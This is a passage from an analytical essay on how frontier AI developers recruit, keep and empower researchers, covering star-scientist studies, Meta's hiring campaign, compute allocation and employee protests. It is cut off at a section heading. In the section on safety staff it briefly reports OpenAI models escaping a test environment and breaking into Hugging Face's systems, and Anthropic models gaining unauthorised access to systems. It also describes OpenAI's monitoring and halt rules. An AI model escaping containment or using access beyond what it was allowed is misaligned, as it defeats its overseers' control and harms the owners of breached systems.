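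They also found no greater loss among co-authors at the star's own institution than among those elsewhere. This suggests that a medical school shares the benefit of its star with other institutions. A frontier developer probably keeps more of it, since its researchers may not discuss their methods with outsiders. When one of them leaves for a competitor, the old employer loses a source of ideas, as it would if the researcher had died, but the competitor also gains one.

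Azoulay and his colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in fields that rely more on expensive equipment, as AI does. When a researcher leaves, those who remain still have the chips and the code, which should reduce the loss, but they may also waste more compute without her judgement.

Stars can also hold a field back. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a follow-up study in which scientists who had never worked with a star published 8 per cent more in the star's field after the star died. Their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the field. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. A developer that puts a celebrated researcher in charge of model design might discourage its younger staff from trying other designs.

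### What a star loses by moving

A researcher who changes employers keeps her skill but leaves behind colleagues, tools and routines. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) studied how much these matter for stock analysts, following 1,052 stars at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual survey of money managers ranked her among the best in her industry. Analysts are convenient to study because those who change banks usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients.

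After a move, the analysts' performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still below its old level five years later. It fell most when analysts left one of the six largest banks for a smaller one. One who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that his former assistant could have obtained within an hour. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) report in *Can They Take It With Them?* that analysts who moved between equally capable banks recovered after two years. Those who moved to a better bank, or who brought teammates with them, showed no significant decline.

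Part of the fall may reflect status rather than the quality of the analysts' work, because the scores came from clients, who may have thought less of an analyst once she worked for a less famous bank. Investors were also sceptical about such hires. When the banks Groysberg and his colleagues studied announced that they had hired a star, their share prices fell by an average of 0.74 per cent.

If AI researchers resemble stock analysts, those who leave a rich developer for a startup with few chips should do worse than those who move between Google, OpenAI and Meta. A developer should also get better results from hiring a group than from hiring its members one by one. AI researchers may depend on their employers even more than analysts do, because testing a frontier model takes far more computing power than writing an analyst's report. But most developers use similar chips, programming tools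 and model designs, so a researcher who moves has less to relearn.

Hiring a star can also hurt the existing staff. Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro, who also studied financial analysts, found that a new star's lower-status colleagues could lose resources and do worse work, which hurt the firm as a whole, according to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine.

### Meta's recruitment campaign

In early 2025 Meta had plenty of chips and money, but its reputation in AI was declining. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users that April, and Arena's organisers criticised Meta for entering a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. That summer its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited researchers for Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

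OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta's offer to Tulloch could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms. Such packages consist largely of shares earned over several years, so the totals are much higher than what anyone received at the start.

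Even these sums were modest next to Meta's other spending. tportal's *Meta predstavila svoj dosad 'najmoćniji AI model'* reports that Meta recruited more than 50 specialists from leading AI organisations and invested about $72 billion in 2025. Paying 50 people Deitke's package would have cost about $3.1 billion a year, or 4 per cent of that investment, and the actual cost was surely lower. A company that spends so much on equipment can rationally pay a lot for people who might make better use of it.

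The campaign's first result was Muse Spark, a model that Meta released in April 2026, about nine months after forming the new unit. In Meta's own tests, it beat competitors in some areas and trailed them in others. Meta also claimed that its new methods could match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, better methods contributed to the improvement, not just more chips. Outsiders can't verify the claim because Meta didn't publish the training details.

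The campaign therefore seems to have achieved part of its aim. Many researchers had dismissed Meta's earlier model but took the later one seriously, though Meta did not take the lead. It is harder to say how much the famous recruits contributed, because Meta had also bought more compute, invested in Scale AI, reorganised its research and put new people in charge. A better test would compare Meta with a company that spent as much on chips but hired unknown researchers.

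DeepSeek comes closest to such a company, though it had far less money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his team was mostly recent graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. If his account is right, a developer can reach the frontier without famous researchers. But DeepSeek had time to train its staff, whereas Meta wanted to catch up within months.

Meta's recruiting hurt its older AI teams. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the group that contained most of the expensive recruits. Meta said the cuts would speed up decisions. They also fit the pattern that Prato and Ferraro found among analysts.

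Competitors had to pay as well. According to The Verge, OpenAI promised special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about a third of its staff in August 2025. Meta's offers could therefore weaken a rival slightly even when the rival's researchers turned them down.

Several of Meta's recruits left within weeks, and at least two returned to OpenAI. Tulloch stayed for eleven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until the company launched its Muse models and assistant. Meta got his help with the launch but will need someone else for later models.

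### Google's departures

Noam Shazeer was one of eight authors of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The eight declared that they had contributed equally, but Shazeer has since become much better known than most of the others, partly for later work. According to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*, he left Google in 2021 after the company had been slow to release products based on such models. He went on to co-found Character.AI. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* puts the 2024 deal that brought him back to Google at $2.7 billion. The deal also brought over his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, and part of their research team.

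Google made Shazeer a leader of its Gemini models alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and Gemini's reputation improved greatly while he was there. In March 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Arena. But he shared the leadership, and Google had its own chips and many other researchers, so nobody outside the company can say how much he added. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*).

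Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined the Anthropic team that handles the first stage of training, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the departures.

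| Researcher | Main moves | Length of the last completed stay |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Google; Character.AI, 2021; Google, 2024; OpenAI, June 2026 | Under two years |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab, 2025; OpenAI, January 2026; Meta, August 2026 | About seven months |
| Andrew Tulloch | OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab, 2025; Meta, October 2025; left in September 2026 | About eleven months |
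| John Jumper | Google DeepMind; Anthropic, announced in June 2026 | Nearly nine years |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI; Tesla, 2017; OpenAI, 2023; his own company, 2024; Anthropic, May 2026 | About two years |

Most of these stays were short even by Wall Street standards. Groysberg and his colleagues found that 36 per cent of star analysts there left their new bank within three years. But the press writes about researchers who move rather than those who stay, so the table doesn't show how long a typical noted researcher remains.

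Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost as much as $270 billion in market value on Monday 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement. Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) calls the two departures the immediate trigger, but also mentions worries about Alphabet's spending and an interview, published the day before, in which Microsoft's chief executive suggested that AI models were becoming interchangeable. Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* adds that the shares had held up in the days after the news about Shazeer. Because several pieces of bad news coincided, the fall can't show how much investors valued either man.

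The loss was also about a hundred times what Google had reportedly paid to get Shazeer and his colleagues back, and far more than any plausible estimate of what two people's future work is worth. If the departures caused much of the fall, investors probably treated them as inside information. Shazeer and Jumper knew far more than any shareholder about Google's next models, and both had chosen to work elsewhere. Investors could easily have read too much into this, since people also change jobs because they are bored or have quarrelled with a colleague.

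### What draws researchers?

The 钛媒体 commentary blames a mismatch between Google's advertising business and its AI mission. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also depends on advertising and attracted dozens of researchers in a few months. Public farewells don't explain much either, because people who change jobs usually praise both their old and new teams, as Shazeer did.

Pay clearly matters to some researchers. Deitke turned down one offer and accepted another worth twice as much. Others refused very large sums, but a refusal is hard to interpret when the researcher already owns shares in a startup whose value is rising.

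Compute also attracts researchers. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted as few as possible and the most GPUs. He had many GPUs to offer, so his account was also an advertisement, but it agrees with what Gelles and colleagues found among academia's heaviest users of compute. Having plenty of chips may not be enough to attract researchers if they can't use them. Hindustan Times reported that former Google employees said researchers there had to navigate internal politics to get computing power.

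Researchers also value the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated what this is worth to them from the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Employers that gave scientists more room to publish and pursue their own research offered lower pay, even when he excluded universities. This relationship did not appear when he compared offers across different people, which suggests that differences in ability had been hiding it.

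Stern's biologists were at the start of their careers, when publications matter most. A researcher as famous as Shazeer no longer needs them to become known. Publications also make a young scientist visible to other employers, so the biologists may have accepted lower pay partly to improve their chances of a future job. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attract famous researchers despite their secrecy, presumably because they offer money, compute and interesting problems. But a researcher who starts her career inside such a company has fewer ways to build a reputation like the one Shazeer gained from published work.

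SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through public profiles and other online records. In its 2025 report on technology jobs, it estimated that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic had hired were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

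SignalFire's data make it likely that Anthropic was unusually good at keeping people in the years the data cover, but they don't show why. Many observers credit its mission, since Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to safety. Employees who left would also have given up part of the gain on their shares, which were rising fast as the company's valuation went from about $18 billion in early 2024 to $61.5 billion in March 2025. OpenAI had more employees than Anthropic, so if the eightfold difference is a simple count of moves, it partly reflects OpenAI's size. The data also predate Meta's campaign and cover ordinary employees as well as noted researchers.

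### An asset that can resign

Unlike the chips and data a developer owns, its researchers can leave for a competitor. California, where most American frontier developers have their main research offices, enforces almost no agreements that forbid employees to do so. Trade-secret law protects particular files and methods but not a person's general skill, and in practice the two are hard to separate.

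Employers try to keep researchers by paying them in shares that they receive only if they stay. This makes leaving more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a competitor that wants someone badly enough can compensate her for the shares she would lose. Companies that develop their own stars, as Groysberg and his colleagues recommend, can still lose them. Jumper left Google DeepMind even though it had put him in charge of AlphaFold six months after he finished his doctorate.

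When a researcher leaves, the company keeps only what she contributed to its code and models and what she taught its other staff, so a hire is worthwhile only if she does this before leaving. Tulloch was at Meta for eleven months, which was enough for one family of models. The effect of a hire on investors is harder to keep, and the researcher's departure may even reverse it, as may have happened at Google in June 2026.

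Researchers depend on their employers too. Groysberg (2011) found that the analysts he studied could take less with them to a new employer than they thought, despite the common belief that knowledge workers own their means of production and can take them anywhere. AI researchers can't take a data centre with them. By Emerson's reasoning, their power comes from having several rich companies to choose from, which also gives them some influence over their employers' policies.

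Frontier AI developers have been competing for skilled employees, whereas Bourdieu thought owners could keep such employees weak by making them compete with one another. The developers' competition could weaken if investors stopped financing new laboratories, two large developers merged, or AI systems took over enough of the research.

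## How do compute budgets decide who matters inside a developer?

A researcher who joins a frontier developer for its compute still has to persuade her managers to let her use it. Teams inside the company compete for compute, and a team that gets more can run the experiments it needs to win a larger budget next time. Organisation theorists described the same pattern in other institutions in the 1970s.

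### How departments gain power

*The bases and use of power in organizational decision making* (Salancik and Pfeffer, 1974) studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois. It measured power by asking department heads how influential each department was and by counting each department's members on important university committees. The most powerful departments tended to be those that brought in the most outside grants and contracts, which also helped pay the university's general costs. National prestige and the relative size of the graduate programme predicted power almost as well. Powerful departments in turn got more of the university's resources, especially when those resources were scarce and departments badly needed them.

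These are correlations within one university, so some departments may have won grants because the university had favoured them earlier. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, similarly found that bargaining between coalitions was easiest to detect in a university's budget when resources were relatively scarce. Compute is scarce even at the richest AI developers, so internal politics should affect its allocation more than the allocation of, say, office space.

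*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces power to the division of labour. A unit is powerful if it copes well with uncertainty, if its work is central to the organisation, and if others can't easily replace it. The theory draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of state-owned tobacco factories, where machine breakdowns were almost the only unpredictable events. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept that knowledge to themselves, which gave them far more power than their formal rank suggested.

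Later tests of the theory had mixed results. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory.

A team at an AI developer could gain power in either of these ways. The team behind a popular chatbot brings in money and attention, like a department with large grants. Engineers who can rescue a failing training run resemble Crozier's maintenance workers, because everyone else's plans depend on them.

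### Where the compute goes

A developer divides its compute among the final training runs for its released models, the experiments that prepare for those runs, its products, and safety work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. These uses overlap. For example, an experiment on making a model more honest may serve both safety and the product.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

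The estimate for final runs is rough. For GPT-4.5, which was probably the most expensive, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. Its low values (40,000 chips, 90 days and $1.50 an hour) give about $130 million, and its high values (100,000 chips, 165 days and $3) give about $1.2 billion. The overall spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

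*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
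| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

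If most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, executives have a lot of it to distribute among teams. Some is already committed, since a new model needs its own large experiments. But someone still has to choose which ideas to test, and a researcher whose idea is never tested can't show that it was good.

OpenAI's compute budget has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the company's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. None of these estimates gives a separate figure for safety work, so outsiders learn about it from the company's promises and its staff.

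### The 20 per cent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than humans, meaning how to make them behave as people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The wording left the size of the promise unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table shows what this would mean, assuming that compute could do 100 units of work a year and OpenAI's total then tripled annually.

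| Year | OpenAI's total | Share if the effort gets 20 units every year | Share if it gets 5 units every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the effort less than 1 per cent of its compute by the fourth year.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for "flex" compute in between. The sources said the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

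Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. They agreed with one another and with Leike's public account, which makes a serious shortage very likely. It is less certain that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 after ten months, when more than three years of the promised period remained. It had promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment and expected other teams to contribute, so the compute those teams used might count too. But OpenAI never published a calculation that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the promise.

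The team's weakness fits the theory of Hickson and his colleagues. The team dealt with a large uncertainty, but most of the company did not expect to face it for years. OpenAI could release its next product without the team's results, so other teams hardly depended on the team.

The Superalignment team also lost its most powerful member, Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage then got worse, though another said the team had been short of compute since the beginning. Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had enough political capital to win arguments over the team's compute. Azoulay and his colleagues had found little sign that scientists suffered from losing a patron when a star scientist died, but those scientists could apply to outside bodies for grants, while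 the Superalignment team could get frontier-scale compute only from its employer.

OpenAI benefited from the announcement before it had delivered the compute. In the announcement, the company showed the public that it took the danger seriously and invited researchers to apply to the team. A developer can therefore improve its reputation by promising compute, without giving up much, at least until employees contradict the promise.

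Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that after Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. This could help safety researchers by bringing them closer to the people who build the models. But it leaves nobody with a separate safety budget to defend, and outsiders can no longer tell when the resources for safety work shrink.

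### A star whose requests failed

Jerry Tworek had far better credentials for winning an internal dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* describes him as a key figure in building GPT-4 and ChatGPT. He then ran the team responsible for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. He left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

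The *Financial Times* gave a fuller account a few weeks later, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. According to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), as reprinted in The Irish Times, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Over the preceding months, those who didn't work on large language models had often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas properly. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT.

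Tworek wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned earlier. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

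Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's description. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His statement could be true even if the employees were right, because much of the long-term research may have concerned language models. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that research used most of OpenAI's compute, but they don't show how it was divided among researchers.

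The pattern resembles the one at the University of Illinois. About 800 million people used ChatGPT, and in December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve it after Google released a stronger model. The teams working on ChatGPT brought in money and dealt with the company's most urgent problem. Tworek had contributed as much to that success as almost anyone, but this did not get him compute for a different line of research. Success on one project evidently does little to help a researcher get resources for another when the chief scientist doubts the idea.

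Executives who cared only about results might have made the same decisions. One former employee told the *Financial Times* that a company in such an expensive race often has to concentrate on what it knows best. An outsider would have to compare equally promising proposals from powerful and weak teams to separate politics from scientific judgement. No developer has published its rejected requests, and even executives at the same company could disagree about which proposals were equally promising.

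### Do incidents give safety staff more power?

Safety and ethics staff have long struggled for standing in technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with people responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The interviewees found it hard to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express their work in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Staff who raised a problem often did so at their own risk, and those from marginalised groups risked the most.

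The incidents of 2026 changed what other teams needed from safety staff. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. A few weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delaying its largest planned run. It also began moving its research to more secure computing environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

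OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch its most capable models for misconduct during training and tests that involve tools. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they do not establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

This monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. The figure is easy to confuse with the promise of 2023, but it is not a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. If OpenAI monitored half of its computing in this way, the monitoring would use compute equal to 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

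The two also differ in what makes OpenAI provide the compute. The Superalignment team had to ask for compute each quarter, and executives could refuse without delaying a product. Under OpenAI's new rules, a training run that involves tools can't go ahead without monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Safety work has become central in the sense used by Hickson and his colleagues, because other teams can't finish their work without it.

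All this is OpenAI's own account, and others doubt how much has changed. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal models, code and staff. These organisations' reports could show whether employees follow the new rules.

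Individual safety staff may also gain less influence than safety work does. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the summer of 2026 after less than a year, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left before her. Senior people leave for many reasons, so neither exit proves that the company ignored them. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If they can, its human staff will become easier to replace even though the company will depend on that work more than ever.

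About 150 of Anthropic's product engineers worked temporarily on security, reliability and privacy, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Security had taken staff from the teams that bring in revenue, the opposite of what Salancik and Pfeffer's findings would suggest. Anthropic mentioned the move while explaining its response to incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to computer systems. But the engineers had moved during an earlier security campaign, so those incidents may not have been the cause. The move was also temporary, and it involved people rather than compute.

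A safety team may still gain more from borrowing other teams' engineers than from a larger budget of its own. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that many of its safety goals require people in different departments to coordinate. A safety team can find a weakness in a product by itself but often needs the product's engineers to fix it.

The incidents have most clearly benefited teams that deal with immediate threats, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. There is less evidence that teams studying ethics or the control of future systems have gained, and no training run has to wait for their results. Even the teams handling immediate threats may struggle to keep their position. Crozier's maintenance workers remained powerful because machines kept breaking down. If OpenAI's safeguards work, serious incidents will become rare, and executives may start to question whether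 monitoring needs its compute. A compulsory safety review protects these teams better than the memory of an incident does, but OpenAI wrote that rule itself and can change it.

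## When can researchers change their employer's policy?

Employees who think a safety rule is too weak can argue for a stronger one or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people react when a company, party or state they belong to gets worse.

Hirschman pointed out that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but that if leaving is too easy, the best critics go first. When a public school declines, for example, the parents who care most about education move their children to another school and stop complaining to the head teacher. Loyalty makes such people stay longer and gives them a reason to speak up, but it only helps them if managers still believe they could leave.

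A researcher's objection should carry the most weight when her threat to leave is credible, losing her would do the company serious harm, and many colleagues share her view. A company can usually replace one person, but if a whole team leaves, the team's projects stop. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have worked at AI companies partly because executives fear they will struggle to keep and hire talent. He wants more such objections, so he is not a neutral judge of how well they have worked.

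Managers also have to consider what giving in would cost. Suppose 40 researchers threaten to leave over a policy, managers expect a quarter of them to go, and each departure would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $200 million, so the company should abandon a policy worth $25 million to it, but not one worth $1 billion.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no details. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chair, and he resigned the same day. Three senior researchers, including Pachocki, resigned that night.

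Microsoft and other investors pressed the board all weekend to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter demanding that it reinstate both men and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join Microsoft's new group, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and more than 700 eventually did. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

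According to Fortune (2023), the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis, and Nadella's job guarantee forced the board to give way. The order of events supports this, since the board had resisted investors all weekend and relented only after the employees' letter. But the staff could not have made such a strong threat without Microsoft, which had money, chips and rights to OpenAI's models, so whole teams could have moved there and continued much of their work. Microsoft's offer would have put little pressure on the board if few employees had been willing to accept it.

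It is much harder to tell why so many people signed. Many were loyal to Altman or to their colleagues. They also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. And they were under pressure from one another. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* repeats Brockman's account that employees gathered at homes around the Bay Area and gave speeches in backyards. One employee later told *Business Insider* that nobody had wanted to work for Microsoft.

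Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that employees had believed OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned. She also cited the share sale, attachment to colleagues and fear of retaliation as reasons they supported his return. She was a party to the dispute, but her explanation allows for employees having had different motives.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why a nearly unanimous protest reveals little about what its members believe. Imagine 100 people, of whom one will protest alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on. The first person's protest eventually leads all 100 to protest. But if the person who was waiting for one other now waits for two, only the first person protests, even though the group's opinions have hardly changed. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who would never have signed first may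 have signed once 500 others had.

To separate these motives, we would need to know when each employee signed and how many shares they held, which OpenAI has not published. If money mattered most, the employees with the most shares should have signed first. Microsoft's technology chief promised to match employees' pay, which would have reduced their losses, so the share sale probably doesn't explain the letter by itself.

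The employees had used their power to restore a leader, not to change how OpenAI did research or handled risk. Safety staff who left the following spring, including Sutskever, Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger (Fortune, 2024), had much less effect. They left a few at a time, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team once its two leaders had gone.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories, who worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI development if needed. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes a stronger demand, that the government slow development so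 that safety measures can catch up. Someone could support the milder version without wanting a slowdown now, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories wanted one.

The signatories had good reason to address the government instead of their employers. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed on a pause. A chief executive who shares the researchers' worries can therefore still refuse their request. Threatening to quit is also less effective here than it was in 2023, because a researcher who objects to the race gains little by joining another company in it.

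On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post had more than 125 million views. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees start to receive shares only after six, so he owned none. This made him more believable, since he had given up money to speak and couldn't profit from exaggerating Anthropic's abilities. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do under more pressure.

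Anthropic could easily do without one recent recruit, but Coxon's resignation hurt it more because employees who stayed agreed with him in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar warnings that week. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Granovetter's model fits this well, because people who had been afraid to seem extreme could now see that others shared their view.

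Some employees also urged executives to pause development. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down if its rivals did. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed it.

The speed of these responses suggests that Coxon and his colleagues influenced them, but the companies had other reasons to act. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had paused part of its training in August. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, a day after Coxon's post, and a company seldom prepares a national policy in a day. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained the proposal as a response to new capabilities. Amodei had also argued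 for regulation the year before. So Coxon probably affected the timing and prominence of the executives' statements more than their content.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Pressure inside the companies continued. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who were worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Many employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

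Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that this training will not begin before January. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to improve its safeguards. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

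This delay was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than a statement would have been, and it gave the worried employees some of what they wanted. But Amodei may have ordered it without any pressure from them. OpenAI had recently delayed its own models, and sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Comparing Anthropic with a developer that had similar incidents but quieter staff would help show whether employee pressure mattered. That comparison is difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI have the most outspoken researchers, and their models also caused the best-known incidents.

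### A donation, two bills and a drone contract

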